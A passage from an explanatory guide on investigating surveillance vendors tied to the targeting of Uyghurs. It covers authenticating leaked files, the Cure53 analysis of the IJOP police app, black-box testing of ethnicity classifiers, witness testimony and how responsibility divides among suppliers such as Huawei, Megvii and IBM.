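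The code that generated reports contained references to Facebook data, recordings of calls and a list of "high-risk words". Much of this material was not in the leaked copy, and The Intercept wrote that it could not confirm how much of it the authorities collected. This caution was sensible, since a programmer may create a field that nobody fills in. Landasoft and the Foreign Ministry did not respond.

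Grauer wrote The Intercept's story and later obtained the Landasoft emails for AP. AP said it was reporting the existence of its leaks for the first time, so its database is probably not the one The Intercept reported on. But neither outlet identifies its source, so an investigator would need to ask Grauer whether the same person supplied both leaks before treating them as independent.

### The Xinjiang Police Files

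The Xinjiang Police Files came from police computers in two counties, Konasheher and Tekes. An anonymous hacker gave them to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. The files include speeches by senior officials, instructions for camp guards, spreadsheets of residents and more than 5,000 photographs of people in police stations or detention centres. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes the authentication checks in unusual detail.

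Each photograph's filename consisted of the person's identity number and the time the picture was taken. Zenz's team extracted records of about 301,000 people from 454 spreadsheets in the cache and found 4,989 of the photographed people among them. Chinese identity numbers include the holder's date of birth, and their second-to-last digit is odd for men and even for women. The team sorted the photographs by the age and sex in the numbers and looked for faces that did not match. They found a few, such as young children with an older adult's number. Zenz regards a few such errors as normal in Xinjiang's records.

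Investigators can also check the last character of an identity number, which is calculated from the other 17. An invented number would have the correct last character only about one time in 11. A careful forger could calculate it, so this check would mainly catch careless ones.

Zenz also sorted the photographs by time and place and played them back quickly. Pictures from the same session showed the same wall marks and the same minders in the same clothes. Most of the usual camera metadata was missing, which Zenz attributed to later processing or to a camera connected directly to a police computer.

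Zenz matched only 209 of the identity numbers with outside sources, about 4% of the people identified. Of these, 195 came from an earlier leak that Zenz had also obtained, nine from government websites, three from an unsecured database of the face-recognition company SenseNets, and two from the Xinjiang Victims Database. Zenz reasonably argues that a forger would have used more numbers that were already public. The low overlap therefore helps to rule out a crude forgery, but it does little to identify the people in the pictures.

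Public records were more helpful for the speeches. China's police minister, Zhao Kezhi, visited Xinjiang at the time given in the transcript, and a summary on a local government website repeats key phrases from it, as Zenz noted in ChinaFile. Another speech, by Xinjiang's then Communist Party leader Chen Quanguo, was dated 28 May without a year, but Chen called that day the third of Ramadan. Ramadan began on the evening of 26 May in 2017, so the remark fits that year, within a day depending on how one counts, and does not fit the years before or after.

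VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just ‘Lies and Rumors’* summarised the checks that fourteen news organisations then made. The BBC rang more than 150 police officers and officials on numbers from the files, and several confirmed their names and jobs. Uyghurs abroad recognised missing relatives in the photographs. Some pictures contained location data that placed them near the detention centre Zenz had identified. USA Today cautioned that the group could not independently verify all the data and photographs.

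The files are about the police and the camps, so they help a case against a vendor only indirectly. Of about 23,400 minority adults from Konasheher who had probably been in some form of detention, the IJOP had "recommended" just over 10,000 for detention or closer examination. It also recommended detaining a girl who was 14 when the police took her. It had flagged her because of a link to an existing police case, and the authorities had also detained her father, an official. AP's emails connect Landasoft to the IJOP, and Zenz's spreadsheets connect the IJOP to named detainees. Together they come much closer to a complete case than either does alone, although a recommendation does not establish that the IJOP caused each detention.

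### The Geedge Networks files

On 11 September 2025, a hacktivist group published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks and a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge makes technology for the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship and surveillance. Wu (2025) lists the contents in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, written for GFW Report, a group that studies the firewall. The files include source code, work logs and internal messages, but nearly 500 gigabytes are an archive of software packages, so there is less to read than the total suggests.

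A consortium that included the digital forensics laboratory InterSecLab, Amnesty International and several newspapers worked on the Geedge files for months before their release. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reported on minutes of a July 2024 meeting in Ürümqi about stopping people from bypassing internet controls. The minutes described this as a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation" and linked it to counter-terrorism. The newspaper also compared the leak with public remarks by Geedge's co-founder, Fang Binxing, about expanding abroad, and with a job advertisement for staff willing to travel to Pakistan, one of the countries in the files. Geedge did not answer the newspaper's questions.

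Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) checked the Pakistani part of the leak against trade data. The data showed a Chinese state-owned company, ELINC China, shipping a particular server model to a Pakistani firm, and similar-looking servers appeared in screenshots from Pakistan. Amnesty also named companies outside China whose equipment was used in the system, including Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France.

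The most convincing check came a year later, when Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of Geedge's main product from the leaked code. Their paper, *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, reports that peculiarities in the copy's behaviour, such as the way it generated random numbers, also appeared in the live Great Firewall. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (2026), the product is one of the firewall's three known filters. To fake the code, a forger would have had to write a working firewall with the same quirks as the real one. The match authenticates only the code, so other leaked documents, such as meeting minutes, still need separate checks.

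*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) shows why a genuine file can still mislead. The researchers extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tested whether networks in China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria blocked them. About 319,000, or fewer than 5%, were blocked, so a name's appearance in the leak did not establish that the site was censored. Customers' blocklists were rare in the leak, and many of the names came from traffic monitoring or the laboratory's research lists. The file labels also needed interpretation, because Geedge used codes for its customers. The researchers took "M22" to mean Myanmar but put a question mark after "XJ=Xinjiang".

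For ethnic targeting, the Geedge files are weaker evidence than the other leaks. They concern internet traffic, and the reported controls in Xinjiang affect everyone there, including Han residents. The most relevant files are minutes and progress reports that Benson and Goldstein (2026) found for *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. In them, Geedge's researchers explored using large language models to combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people they considered "harmful". Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that the current capabilities remain unclear. Minutes like these establish what the company wanted to build, but a vendor could truthfully reply that it never built it.

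### How to authenticate a leak

An investigator should start with the chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the files and when, because each person who passes them on can alter them. On receiving a leak, the investigator calculates a hash of every file, stores the originals and works only on copies. If a court later asks whether anyone has changed an email, the hash can show whether the file has changed since that day, but not whether someone altered it earlier. Wu advises opening such material only on an isolated machine without internet access, since it may contain malware.

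Investigators also examine file metadata, the information that software stores with a file, such as its author, creation date and camera serial number. Anyone can edit metadata, and ordinary copying can change a date by accident, so a single timestamp is weak evidence. Agreement across thousands of files is harder to fake. Zenz compared the times in the photographs' filenames with those in separate police spreadsheets and found very few significant differences.

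Emails sometimes contain much stronger evidence of authenticity, because many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The server calculates hashes of the text and of selected header lines, such as the sender and the date, and signs the result with a secret key. The company publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If somebody has changed a word since the server sent the message, the check fails.

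A valid signature shows that the company's server sent those words, whoever leaked them, but not who typed them or whether they are true. To check a signature, the investigator needs the complete original message and the public key in use when it was sent. A printout or screenshot doesn't preserve the signature, and the company may have since replaced the key. Messages between colleagues on the same server often have no signature. If the leak came from a hack, the hacker could have copied the secret key and used it to sign forgeries. Kang does not mention signatures among AP's checks.

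The next step is to look for details in the leak that nobody outside could have known when it was made, and then to see whether they turn out to be true. Let O be the odds that a document is genuine before the test. After it passes, the odds are

O × P(pass if genuine) / P(pass if forged).

Suppose a genuine document would pass a test 95% of the time. If the detail being tested was already on a website, a forger would probably have copied it, and perhaps 80% of forgeries would pass too. Passing would then raise the odds that the document is genuine by a factor of only about 1.2. If the detail was secret and only 1% of forgeries would pass, the odds would rise by a factor of 95. The cloud companies' replies to AP are therefore stronger evidence than the corporate records, and the match with the live firewall is stronger evidence than Fang's speech. These numbers are only illustrations, and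 multiplying the factors for tests that rely on the same outside source would wrongly treat those tests as independent.

Experts can then check the documents for features that are hard to quantify, such as official phrases, document formats and signatories' ranks. Chinese officials repeat set phrases from higher-level orders, and Zenz traced several from leaders' speeches down to county police plans. But a skilled forger can study the same phrases, and an expert who has argued for years that abuses are happening may too readily believe a document that confirms it. It helps to consult someone with no stake in the answer, and to ask what would have made the document look fake.

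Last, the investigator asks the vendor to respond to the document. A specific denial is useful because others can test it. If Landasoft said that the project manager in the i2 email had never worked there, reporters could look for staff lists or former colleagues. Landasoft and Geedge both stayed silent, but that means very little because companies have many reasons not to talk to foreign journalists. China's Foreign Ministry called the Xinjiang Police Files "cobbled-together material", according to DW's *China* (2022), but did not identify any false pages. This rebuttal is weak because the government could produce the real records.

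### Anonymous sources, selection and forgery

Critics of the Xinjiang Police Files have focused on who supplied and checked them. The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* objects that Zenz won't identify the hacker and that Zenz, who received the files, also wrote the peer-reviewed article authenticating them. The second objection is reasonable, because someone who has staked their reputation on a leak is not a neutral judge of it, and peer reviewers rarely redo the checks. But it doesn't account for the police officers who answered the BBC's calls or the relatives who recognised the photographs. The hacker's anonymity matters less when the documents pass tests that don't depend on trusting the hacker.

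When leakers are anonymous, it is harder to judge what is missing. The people who passed on the Landasoft emails may have left out some that would help the company's defence, such as emails in which managers refused a police request, and the 20,000 emails could be a small part of what the company wrote. Zenz's hacker could not decrypt everything. The files also cover only two counties, so the detention rate of more than 12% of minority adults applies to Konasheher and not necessarily to all of Xinjiang. An investigator can look for gaps, such as a month without emails or replies whose original messages are missing. The vendor also has the complete set and can publish any documents that would correct the picture.

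Zenz admits that someone could plant false documents to discredit research on Xinjiang. The usual answer is that the cache is too large to fake, and Zenz told DW that images are much harder to fake than documents, especially in such numbers. That argument was good in 2022 but is weaker now that image generators can produce thousands of convincing faces cheaply. For a new leak, investigators would have to rely more on evidence a generator cannot supply, such as relatives who recognise someone or officers who answer the phone.

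A large leak can also contain a few false pages among thousands of real ones, so investigators need to authenticate the particular documents on which the accusation against a vendor depends. For Landasoft, these would be the emails about the bug and about i2. Investigators can check the i2 emails against AP's copy of the software, because a program copied from i2 should resemble it in ways that an independent program would not.

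### Risk to people in the data

The files contain the names, identity numbers and family details of people the Chinese authorities can still punish. The Intercept blacked out most names and identity numbers in the reports it quoted. Zenz published photographs of 2,884 detainees but shares the most personal spreadsheets only with researchers who request them. These restrictions make it harder for outsiders to repeat the checks, but a second team can examine the withheld files under the same conditions and report whether its results match.

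The police already have most of this information, so the main risks of publishing it are that others, such as neighbours and employers, will see it and that people will face reprisals because their case has become known abroad. Publication can also help families. By February 2022, nearly half of the people in the Xinjiang Victims Database whose detention began under Chen Quanguo were listed because of an earlier leak, and relatives could search for them there.

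Checking a leaked document can create risks. An officer who confirms a name to the BBC by phone may have to explain the call to a superior, and searching for a phone number on a Chinese website may show the authorities which document a reporter has. While AP was investigating, Chinese authorities tracked down its reporters, stopped them and took them in for questioning.

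## Software analysis, field photographs and testimony

Vendors, police officers and procurement officials wrote most of the evidence discussed so far. Investigators can also produce their own evidence by taking software apart, testing it, identifying equipment in the street and interviewing people who lived under surveillance. A vendor cannot delete this evidence, but readers have to trust the investigators' work, so it matters how much of their method the investigators publish.

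### The Xinjiang police app

Officials in Xinjiang use a phone app to send information to the IJOP, the police platform that flags residents, and to receive orders from it. *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines the app. Its author, Maya Wang, explained in an interview on the organisation's website (Human Rights Watch, 2019) that the app had been publicly available, so the organisation downloaded it.

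A colleague of Wang's first extracted the Chinese text from the app. Wang could read phrases such as "religious atmosphere" and "package delivery" but could not tell how they were related. The organisation then brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, or work out how it operates from the finished program.

Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) describes how a team spent ten days analysing the app. The team used a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into roughly readable code. Most of the programmers' variable names were gone, but the names of screens and database fields had survived. The team then altered the app so that they could open any screen directly, without logging in. Screens that took their contents from the police server stayed blank, so the team read the code for those. They never contacted the server,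 partly to avoid alerting the operators.

The code included functions that the app's screens did not show. For example, when an official used one form to report someone who had stayed abroad too long, the app also attached the official's identity and location to the report.

The app's database had fields for each resident's height, blood type, political status and "religious atmosphere". Officials could also assign people to 36 "person types". These included unofficial imams, people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, people who seldom used their front door and households that used an abnormal amount of electricity. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

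The central system sent officials on "investigative missions". If a household used too much electricity, an official visited and chose a reason from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or "no explanation". When a checkpoint flagged someone, the code allowed three responses: collecting information, holding the person for interrogation or arresting them immediately. Cure53 thought that headquarters set the response and that officers might be able to change it.

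The app is not evidence of an ethnicity classifier. None of the 36 types is an ethnic group, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the system collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. The database has a field called "NATION", the word Dahua's programmers used for ethnicity, but an official could have copied the entry from an identity card. However, the types based on religion would apply almost entirely to Muslims.

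The programmers had also left two invented missions in the code. One concerns a man with a Chinese placeholder name who displays "strong religiousness". In the other, officers must investigate a "suspicious person" called Maimaiti Muhemuti, a Chinese spelling of a Uyghur name. Both men's identity numbers begin with the code for Moyu, the county where Hikvision won its mosque contract. Both numbers also fail the check on the last character, so the programmers probably made the numbers up. Their choice of a Uyghur from southern Xinjiang as an imaginary suspect is good evidence that they knew where the police would use the app and on whom.

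### Who made the app

A copyright notice in the app named Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC). Because anyone can type a copyright notice, Human Rights Watch also checked the app's signing certificate. Developers sign their apps with a secret key, and each app contains a certificate that matches the key. Human Rights Watch found another app that HBFEC had officially released, on a Chinese government website, and the two certificates matched. This means HBFEC signed both apps, unless somebody else had its key.

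The first version of the police app dates from December 2016. HBFEC then belonged entirely to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, which sold it in 2017 but kept an indirect stake of nearly 40%. Procurement notices list a different subsidiary of the same group as the supplier of the IJOP. Two kinds of evidence therefore link the system to the same parent company. Neither HBFEC nor the parent answered Human Rights Watch's letter. The certificate contains no information about Landasoft, whose software the platform also used.

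### What the code could not show

Cure53 graded its 24 findings by how certain it was that each involved a human rights violation. In its index, three are "proven", one is "evident", 15 are "assumed" and five are "unclear". The introduction lists four as proven, probably including the "evident" one. The three proven findings concern the recording of blood type and political views, the electricity checks, and reports on tools that could be used to make explosives. These grades combine technical and legal judgements, and Cure53 acknowledged that final judgements about human rights were not its job.

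The grading is most useful where Cure53 did not confirm its client's suspicions. Human Rights Watch had noticed code for looking up books and wondered whether officers scanned titles against a list of banned works. Cure53 found that no part of the app used that code. It also found no trace of the 26 "sensitive countries" that Human Rights Watch had expected, but warned that the app might represent them by codes.

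Human Rights Watch could not access the central system, and the app's code did not show how much electricity use counted as abnormal, what happened to a report after an official sent it, or whether anyone had filled in a particular field. To establish that officials used the app, the organisation relied on Chinese state media reports and on a person familiar with the app, who recognised the screenshots.

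Human Rights Watch also made a serious mistake when it reported that the app used Megvii's Face++ software to compare people's faces with their identity photographs. Megvii denied any connection with the IJOP, and Human Rights Watch published the denial. On 27 May 2019, Megvii wrote again that, according to its access logs, the Face++ account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch checked and found that the Face++ code belonged to the log-in screen and did not work. The corrected web version of *China's Algorithms of Repression* explains the error and no longer lists Megvii among the companies that should act. The original PDF still contains the claim, so anyone citing the study should use the web version.

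The claim tying Megvii to Xinjiang police had spread before the rights group corrected it. ABC News had to add an update to *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019). The timing was also bad because the US government was reportedly considering whether to blacklist Megvii, as BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted. The government blacklisted the company that October.

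Programmers often leave abandoned code in their products, so finding a vendor's name in an app does not prove that the vendor's software ran. An investigator has to check whether any working part of the app calls that code, as Cure53 did with the book search. The Face++ claim was not among Cure53's 24 findings. The corrected study still describes a function for comparing faces with identity photographs, but does not name the function's maker.

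### Testing an ethnicity classifier from outside

Investigators need a copy of a product to reverse engineer it, but they can run a black-box test just by submitting photographs and recording the results, without seeing how the software works.

A test of a Uyghur classifier would start with photographs of volunteers who had stated their own ethnicity, because a researcher who guessed it from appearance would build a stereotype into the test. The groups should match in age, sex, lighting, pose and camera. If most of the Uyghur men had beards and most of the Han men did not, the software might be detecting beards. The test should include other groups from the region, such as Kazakhs and Hui, to show whether the software distinguishes Uyghurs from them. Each person should appear only once, because results from several pictures of the same face are not independent. The tester should set the cut-off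 score in advance, then repeat the test at other cut-offs.

These invented results show how a tester would read the outcome:

| Group | Faces | Labelled Uyghur | Flag rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 400 | 340 | 85% | 81–88% |
| Kazakh | 400 | 232 | 58% | 53–63% |
| Hui | 400 | 40 | 10% | 7–13% |
| Han | 400 | 32 | 8% | 6–11% |

The confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a flag rate p among n faces, it is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the table, the software clearly singles out Uyghurs, but it also flags more than half of the Kazakhs, so it would work as a detector of Turkic-looking people. The difference between Hui and Han is small enough to be due to chance. With 20 faces per group, an 85% flag rate would have an interval from about 64% to 95%.

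Measuring false alarms takes larger samples. If the software flags none of n Han faces, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In the earlier example of a city where 1% of passers-by are Uyghur, at least half of the alarms would be correct only if that rate were 0.9% or lower. To show this, a tester would need to run about 333 Han faces without a false alarm.

Researchers have run similar tests on commercial software that predicts gender. *Two-Face* (2021) audited Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ using ordinary photographs and filtered versions of them. On the unfiltered photographs, each system's accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points between ethnic groups. The largest gap in any experiment was 93 points, between Latino men and Black women on Face++. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists black-box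 evaluation as a limitation of earlier audits, since a tester can see that the results differ but not why.

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of a commercial Uyghur classifier. IPVM's informed guess, based on its tests of other products, is that such a classifier would be at least as error-prone as gender detection, because the facial differences are subtle and harder to see on video.

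Investigators have difficulty getting access to Uyghur alarms because vendors sell them to police, often through integrators, and the software runs on closed networks. Face++'s gender prediction is easier to audit because Megvii sells it to anyone as an online service. The Uyghur alarm function may also need a separate licence, and export versions may not have it. The cloud services from Alibaba and Kingsoft were probably the best opportunity for testing, since customers could submit their own images, but a tester would have been sending Uyghur faces to a company that could use them to improve its classifier. Vendors can test their own products, but Huawei recorded only that Megvii's alarm had "passed".

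A successful test would prove that one version of one product had the capability. A failed test would prove less, because the vendor might have disabled or removed the function. An investigator with one of the old cameras could also test Hikvision's claim that a firmware update removed minority recognition by running the same photographs before and after the update.

### Identifying cameras in the street

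A photograph of a camera can link a manufacturer to a place without any paperwork. Investigators look for a logo or label and compare the camera's housing shape and lens arrangement with the manufacturer's catalogue. They also need to record where and when they took the picture.

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (May 2023) combines this kind of fieldwork with other evidence on Israel's use of face recognition on Palestinians. In its press release, Amnesty International (2023) described a system called Red Wolf that scans Palestinians' faces at military checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, and adds them to databases without their consent. Amnesty also documented a dense camera network in occupied East Jerusalem, where it identified cameras made by Hikvision and the Dutch company TKH Security. Israel denies that it practises apartheid.

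Amnesty did not accuse either company of making Red Wolf. *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Amnesty could not definitely name the companies behind the system. The identified cameras were in a different city. According to CPO Magazine, there was no public record of who supplied Israel's face-recognition software. Hikvision advertises that its cameras can work with plug-in biometric functions, but such a camera looks the same whether or not it is connected to that software.

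TKH told Amnesty that it no longer supplied its Israeli distributor, according to *OPT*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the findings and the companies' comments. CPO Magazine reported a broader statement, that TKH had not done business with Israel for several years. Both statements could be true even if TKH's cameras are still in use on the streets, because cameras last for years and distributors hold stock. If TKH first released a camera's model after the date it says it stopped supplying the distributor, either the camera arrived some other way or the statement is wrong. A serial number would be better evidence, because the manufacturer can trace it to a shipment.

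Red Wolf, like the mosque cameras in Moyu, needs no ethnicity classifier, because the military decides whose faces to scan. Officers can also sort people by ethnicity themselves. Darren Byler, the anthropologist who examined the Ürümqi police database for The Intercept, photographed a face-recognition checkpoint in the Xinjiang city of Turpan in 2018. Human Rights Watch published the picture with Byler's observation that police waved Han people through a fast lane while Turkic Muslims queued for a thorough check. The picture proves that the equipment was there, but the evidence of discrimination is Byler's testimony.

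### Vera Zhou and other witnesses

Vera Zhou, the student who set off the mall alarm in 2019, told her story to Byler, who had taught at her university. ChinaFile published it in December 2020. Police in her hometown, Kuytun, had detained her in 2017 after they noticed she had used a VPN to reach websites such as her university email. They held her for several months in a cell with 11 other minority women, without formal legal proceedings. After her release, she needed permission to leave her part of town, and the mall alarm sounded because she had gone outside that area.

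Her account is strong evidence of harm, but the harms have different causes. The VPN led to her detention. The mall alarm led guards to pull her aside and her neighbourhood watch unit to warn her. By then, fear of such encounters had made her stay at home. A case against the maker of the checkpoint equipment could include the warning and the fear, but not her months in detention.

The account does not identify an ethnicity classifier. Zhou had scanned her identity card, so the system could look up her name and restrictions. Outside her precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten the card and posed as Han. If that worked, the checkpoints she used were probably not sorting faces by ethnicity. Even then, it would be weak evidence about Uyghur alarms, because Zhou is Hui and software trained to recognise Uyghurs might well have ignored her.

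Her testimony also does not identify a vendor. The same article describes a 2017 feasibility study for a police surveillance system that would use Megvii's Face++, but the study does not show that Megvii's software caught her. It is for Shawan, a town 64 kilometres from Kuytun, and it describes what officials planned to buy. Megvii says that its only business in Xinjiang was selling systems that register hotel guests with the police. An investigator would need a photograph of the equipment or a purchase record from Kuytun to name the vendor at the mall.

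Few witnesses surrounded by guards would notice a manufacturer's name. Investigators should first let the witness describe what happened without prompting, because a question like "Was it a Hikvision camera?" can plant the answer. They could then show the witness pictures of several checkpoint machines, including some the police never used there, and ask which looks familiar.

Other accounts match Zhou's. Alim, a former detainee whose name Human Rights Watch changed, could move around freely for a week after leaving police detention, until an orange alarm went off as he entered a mall. Police told him to avoid public places and said, "They update the list every day." A writer in Allegra Lab's *Totalizing Infrastructures* was in a police station when officers brought in a shaking young Uyghur man whose identity card had set off a checkpoint alarm. Both alarms seem to have come from a list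 of people, not an ethnicity classifier.

Alim's interview also supports the app analysis. Human Rights Watch interviewed him for a report published in September 2018, two months before Cure53 began its work, so he could not have adapted his account to fit the code. The code contained checkpoint alerts about "matched" people, with instructions to question or arrest them. Wang already knew the interviews, which could have influenced Wang's reading of the code, but the options to hold or arrest someone needed little interpretation.

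### The UN assessment

The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. Its staff interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in detention facilities there. They judged each person's reliability and compared the accounts with other sources. They also relied heavily on the Chinese government's own laws, policies and data, and on some leaked documents they considered very likely to be authentic.

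The office called allegations of torture and ill-treatment "credible", but wrote that it could not draw firm conclusions about the exact extent of the abuses. China rejected the assessment as disinformation, and the office published the government's long reply alongside it.

The UN assessment is useful background for a case against a vendor because it comes from an official body that does not compete with surveillance companies or campaign against them. But it is easy to overstate. IPVM, for example, wrote that China had subjected Uyghurs to surveillance and mass detention "which the United Nations said may amount to Crimes Against Humanity". The UN was referring to the extent of arbitrary and discriminatory detention, in the context of wider restrictions on people's rights. It did not classify surveillance alone as a possible crime against humanity, so an investigator who cites the assessment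 against a camera maker still has to connect the cameras to the detentions.

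## Combining the evidence and dividing responsibility among suppliers

No single kind of evidence covers all five links, so investigators have to combine several kinds and then work out what each supplier is responsible for. Huawei's test of Megvii's software shows that a Uyghur alarm existed but not who bought it. Vera Zhou could describe what the mall alarm did to her, but she could not say who had made it.

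### How pieces of evidence add up

The odds calculation for leaked documents also works for claims about a vendor. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator suspects a police bureau bought a certain vendor's Uyghur alarm and puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The investigator then finds an equipment list that is six times more likely to exist if the suspicion is right than if it is wrong, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. If a former engineer supplies independent evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 36 to 4, or 90%.

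Now suppose that the investigator finds no engineer, only a newspaper article about the equipment list. The newspaper would have published it whether or not the bureau really bought the alarm, so the probability stays at 60%. Once the investigator has one piece of evidence, E₁, another piece, E₂, multiplies the odds by

P(E₂ | claim true, E₁) / P(E₂ | claim false, E₁).

For the article, both probabilities are the same, so the factor is 1. Someone who mistook the list and four articles about it for five independent pieces of evidence would calculate odds of 1,944 to 1 from a single document.

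Much evidence is only partly independent. If the newspaper also got the supplier to confirm the sale, only the confirmation counts as new evidence. Two genuine documents can also share a mistake, as when officials copy the same outdated data sheet into a tender and a contract. Some evidence lowers the odds. If the vendor produced a delivery record that was three times as likely to exist if the claim were false as if it were true, odds of 9 to 1 would fall to 3 to 1, a 75% probability.

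A full case needs all five links, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for a gap in another. If an investigator is 90% sure of each link and the links are independent, they should be 59% sure of the whole case (0.9⁵). Their confidence should usually be somewhat higher, because a vendor that has supplied the police is also more likely to have known what they wanted.

The case against Landasoft, the Chinese company behind part of the police platform in Xinjiang, is the closest to complete. The leaked emails cover its knowledge and contracts. Kang also interviewed Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher who visited a district office in Xinjiang's capital in May 2017. There she watched a local official use a Landasoft program that listed residents with tags such as "Goes out at night". When the official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", the screen filled with the names of people whom the police would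 detain and interrogate. Her account adds evidence of the software in use, and it is largely independent of the emails because it came from outside the company.

The evidence is weakest on whether the software caused the harm. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators told AP that officials issued arrest quotas. If so, the police might have detained a similar number of people without Landasoft, and the software would have influenced mainly who was detained. That would still be a serious contribution to what happened to each person on the list, but an investigator could not attribute the size of the whole campaign to the company.

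### One test report and the people who cited it

Within months, many people had condemned the companies on the basis of one document, the Huawei–Megvii report. IPVM collected reactions from seven politicians, four of them in the US Congress and the others in the Canadian, British and European parliaments. The Washington Post had worked on the story with IPVM. When the footballer Antoine Griezmann dropped Huawei, media in countries including Britain, Brazil and Indonesia covered it. The US State Department then cited "media reports" in its annual human rights report.

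The official report, the newspaper coverage and the legislators' response were all based on the same document. They did not make it more likely that Huawei had tested the alarm, because they would have followed even if the document had been misleading. The State Department cited journalists who had cited Huawei's testers, so a campaigner who cites the department is relying on the same source.

Some people who repeated the story added to it. Griezmann wrote carefully of "strong suspicions", but the US senator Ben Sasse accused Huawei of "working to send Uyghurs to torture camps". The test report contained nothing about camps. The State Department listed Hikvision with Huawei and Megvii as a developer of the alarm. There is separate evidence that Hikvision advertised Uyghur recognition, but IPVM's account of the test doesn't mention the company.

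Huawei's admissions about its tests added more to the case than its critics' statements did, because the people who made the admissions had access to the company's records. The admissions strengthen the claim that Huawei tested the alarm, but they barely support the claim that a police force used it, which would require evidence from a customer.

### What each supplier contributes

Sidik also noticed the logos of Oracle, Microsoft and Intel on the screens at the district office. The system ran partly on their products, but none of those companies wrote the tags or chose whom to detain. The table shows how suppliers in different positions usually compare.

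| Supplier | Example | Contribution to ethnic targeting | What it usually knows | What it can do later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm maker | Megvii | The ethnic label | The label's purpose, sometimes the customer | End licences and updates |
| Camera maker | Hikvision | Images, sometimes a built-in classifier | Little if it sells through distributors | Change the firmware, refuse repairs |
| Integrator | China Oly | Connecting and configuring the parts | The customer and its stated purpose | Stop maintaining the system |
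| Software licensor | IBM | Tools for searching and linking records | The licensee and its market | End the licence, but not the use of copies |
| Cloud host | Amazon Web Services | Computing and storage | The account holder and amount of use | Close the account |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Processing power | The first buyer | Refuse further sales |

A company's role can differ from one project to the next. For the Moyu project, Hikvision made the cameras, built the system and agreed to operate it for years, so it should answer for all three roles. In Chengmai, where another company held the contract, Hikvision may have only supplied the product.

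Suppliers' shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If an integrator connects an alarm that it knows will target Uyghurs, it isn't less responsible because the algorithm maker knew too. Dividing responsibility still matters for deciding who did what, who could have stopped the targeting and whom a remedy should reach.

Suppliers often argue that the police would have bought from somebody else, which was probably true of some equipment. Engineers told Kang that the authorities in Xinjiang preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software, because the foreign software performed better and worked with China's existing American-built systems. By that account, a database company made more difference than a camera company whose competitors sold similar cameras. If a supplier was replaceable, its sale made less difference, but that doesn't change what the supplier knew.

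### The general-purpose defence

The defence is partly right, because police use of a common product is weak evidence against its maker. A server does the same work in a hospital as in a police station, and its manufacturer cannot track every unit through distributors and resellers. If companies were responsible for everything later owners did with their computers, few could sell them.

But vendors also use the defence for products they adapted, promoted or tested for police work. Whether it holds depends on what the vendor knew and could have done, which was quite different for Huawei, IBM and Nvidia.

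### Huawei and Megvii's software

After Griezmann ended his contract, Huawei's French office said the company was "not implicated in the development of application layers", the programs that determine how customers use its technology. The test report supports this only in that Megvii wrote the alarm. Huawei supplied the equipment and platform it ran on.

A platform company normally doesn't know what every program on its platform does, but Huawei's staff tested the alarm by name and recorded the result, so Huawei can't easily claim ignorance. IPVM also found that Huawei's website listed Megvii as a certified partner whose software helped to "prevent crime and create a harmonious social atmosphere". That wording suggests the software was meant for police or other security customers.

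In mid-December 2020 Huawei issued a broader statement that it did not "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group". The claim not to sell them is doubtful, because Huawei's marketplace offered a Megvii face-recognition product that the two firms had tested together, although it may not have included the alarm. IPVM also cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that Huawei worked directly with the police in Xinjiang on a range of projects. Huawei therefore had a partner with a Uyghur alarm and police customers in the Uyghur region, but no published record shows both involved in the same project. The evidence undermines any defence that Huawei did not know about the alarm, but it does not refute Huawei's denial that it supplied such a system.

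### IBM and the copied program

IBM's case is harder because the software police used during the crackdown was probably no longer IBM's. According to corporate records Kang examined, IBM licensed Landasoft to sell i2, its police analysis program, to Chinese police. Landasoft later developed its own version. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015.

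If those dates are right, IBM had left before Landasoft signed its Xinjiang police contracts in the autumn of 2015. IBM could withdraw a licence, but it had no practical way to switch off a copy in a police data centre. It could have sued Landasoft over the copying if it had known, although a Chinese court would probably not have ordered the police to stop using the program.

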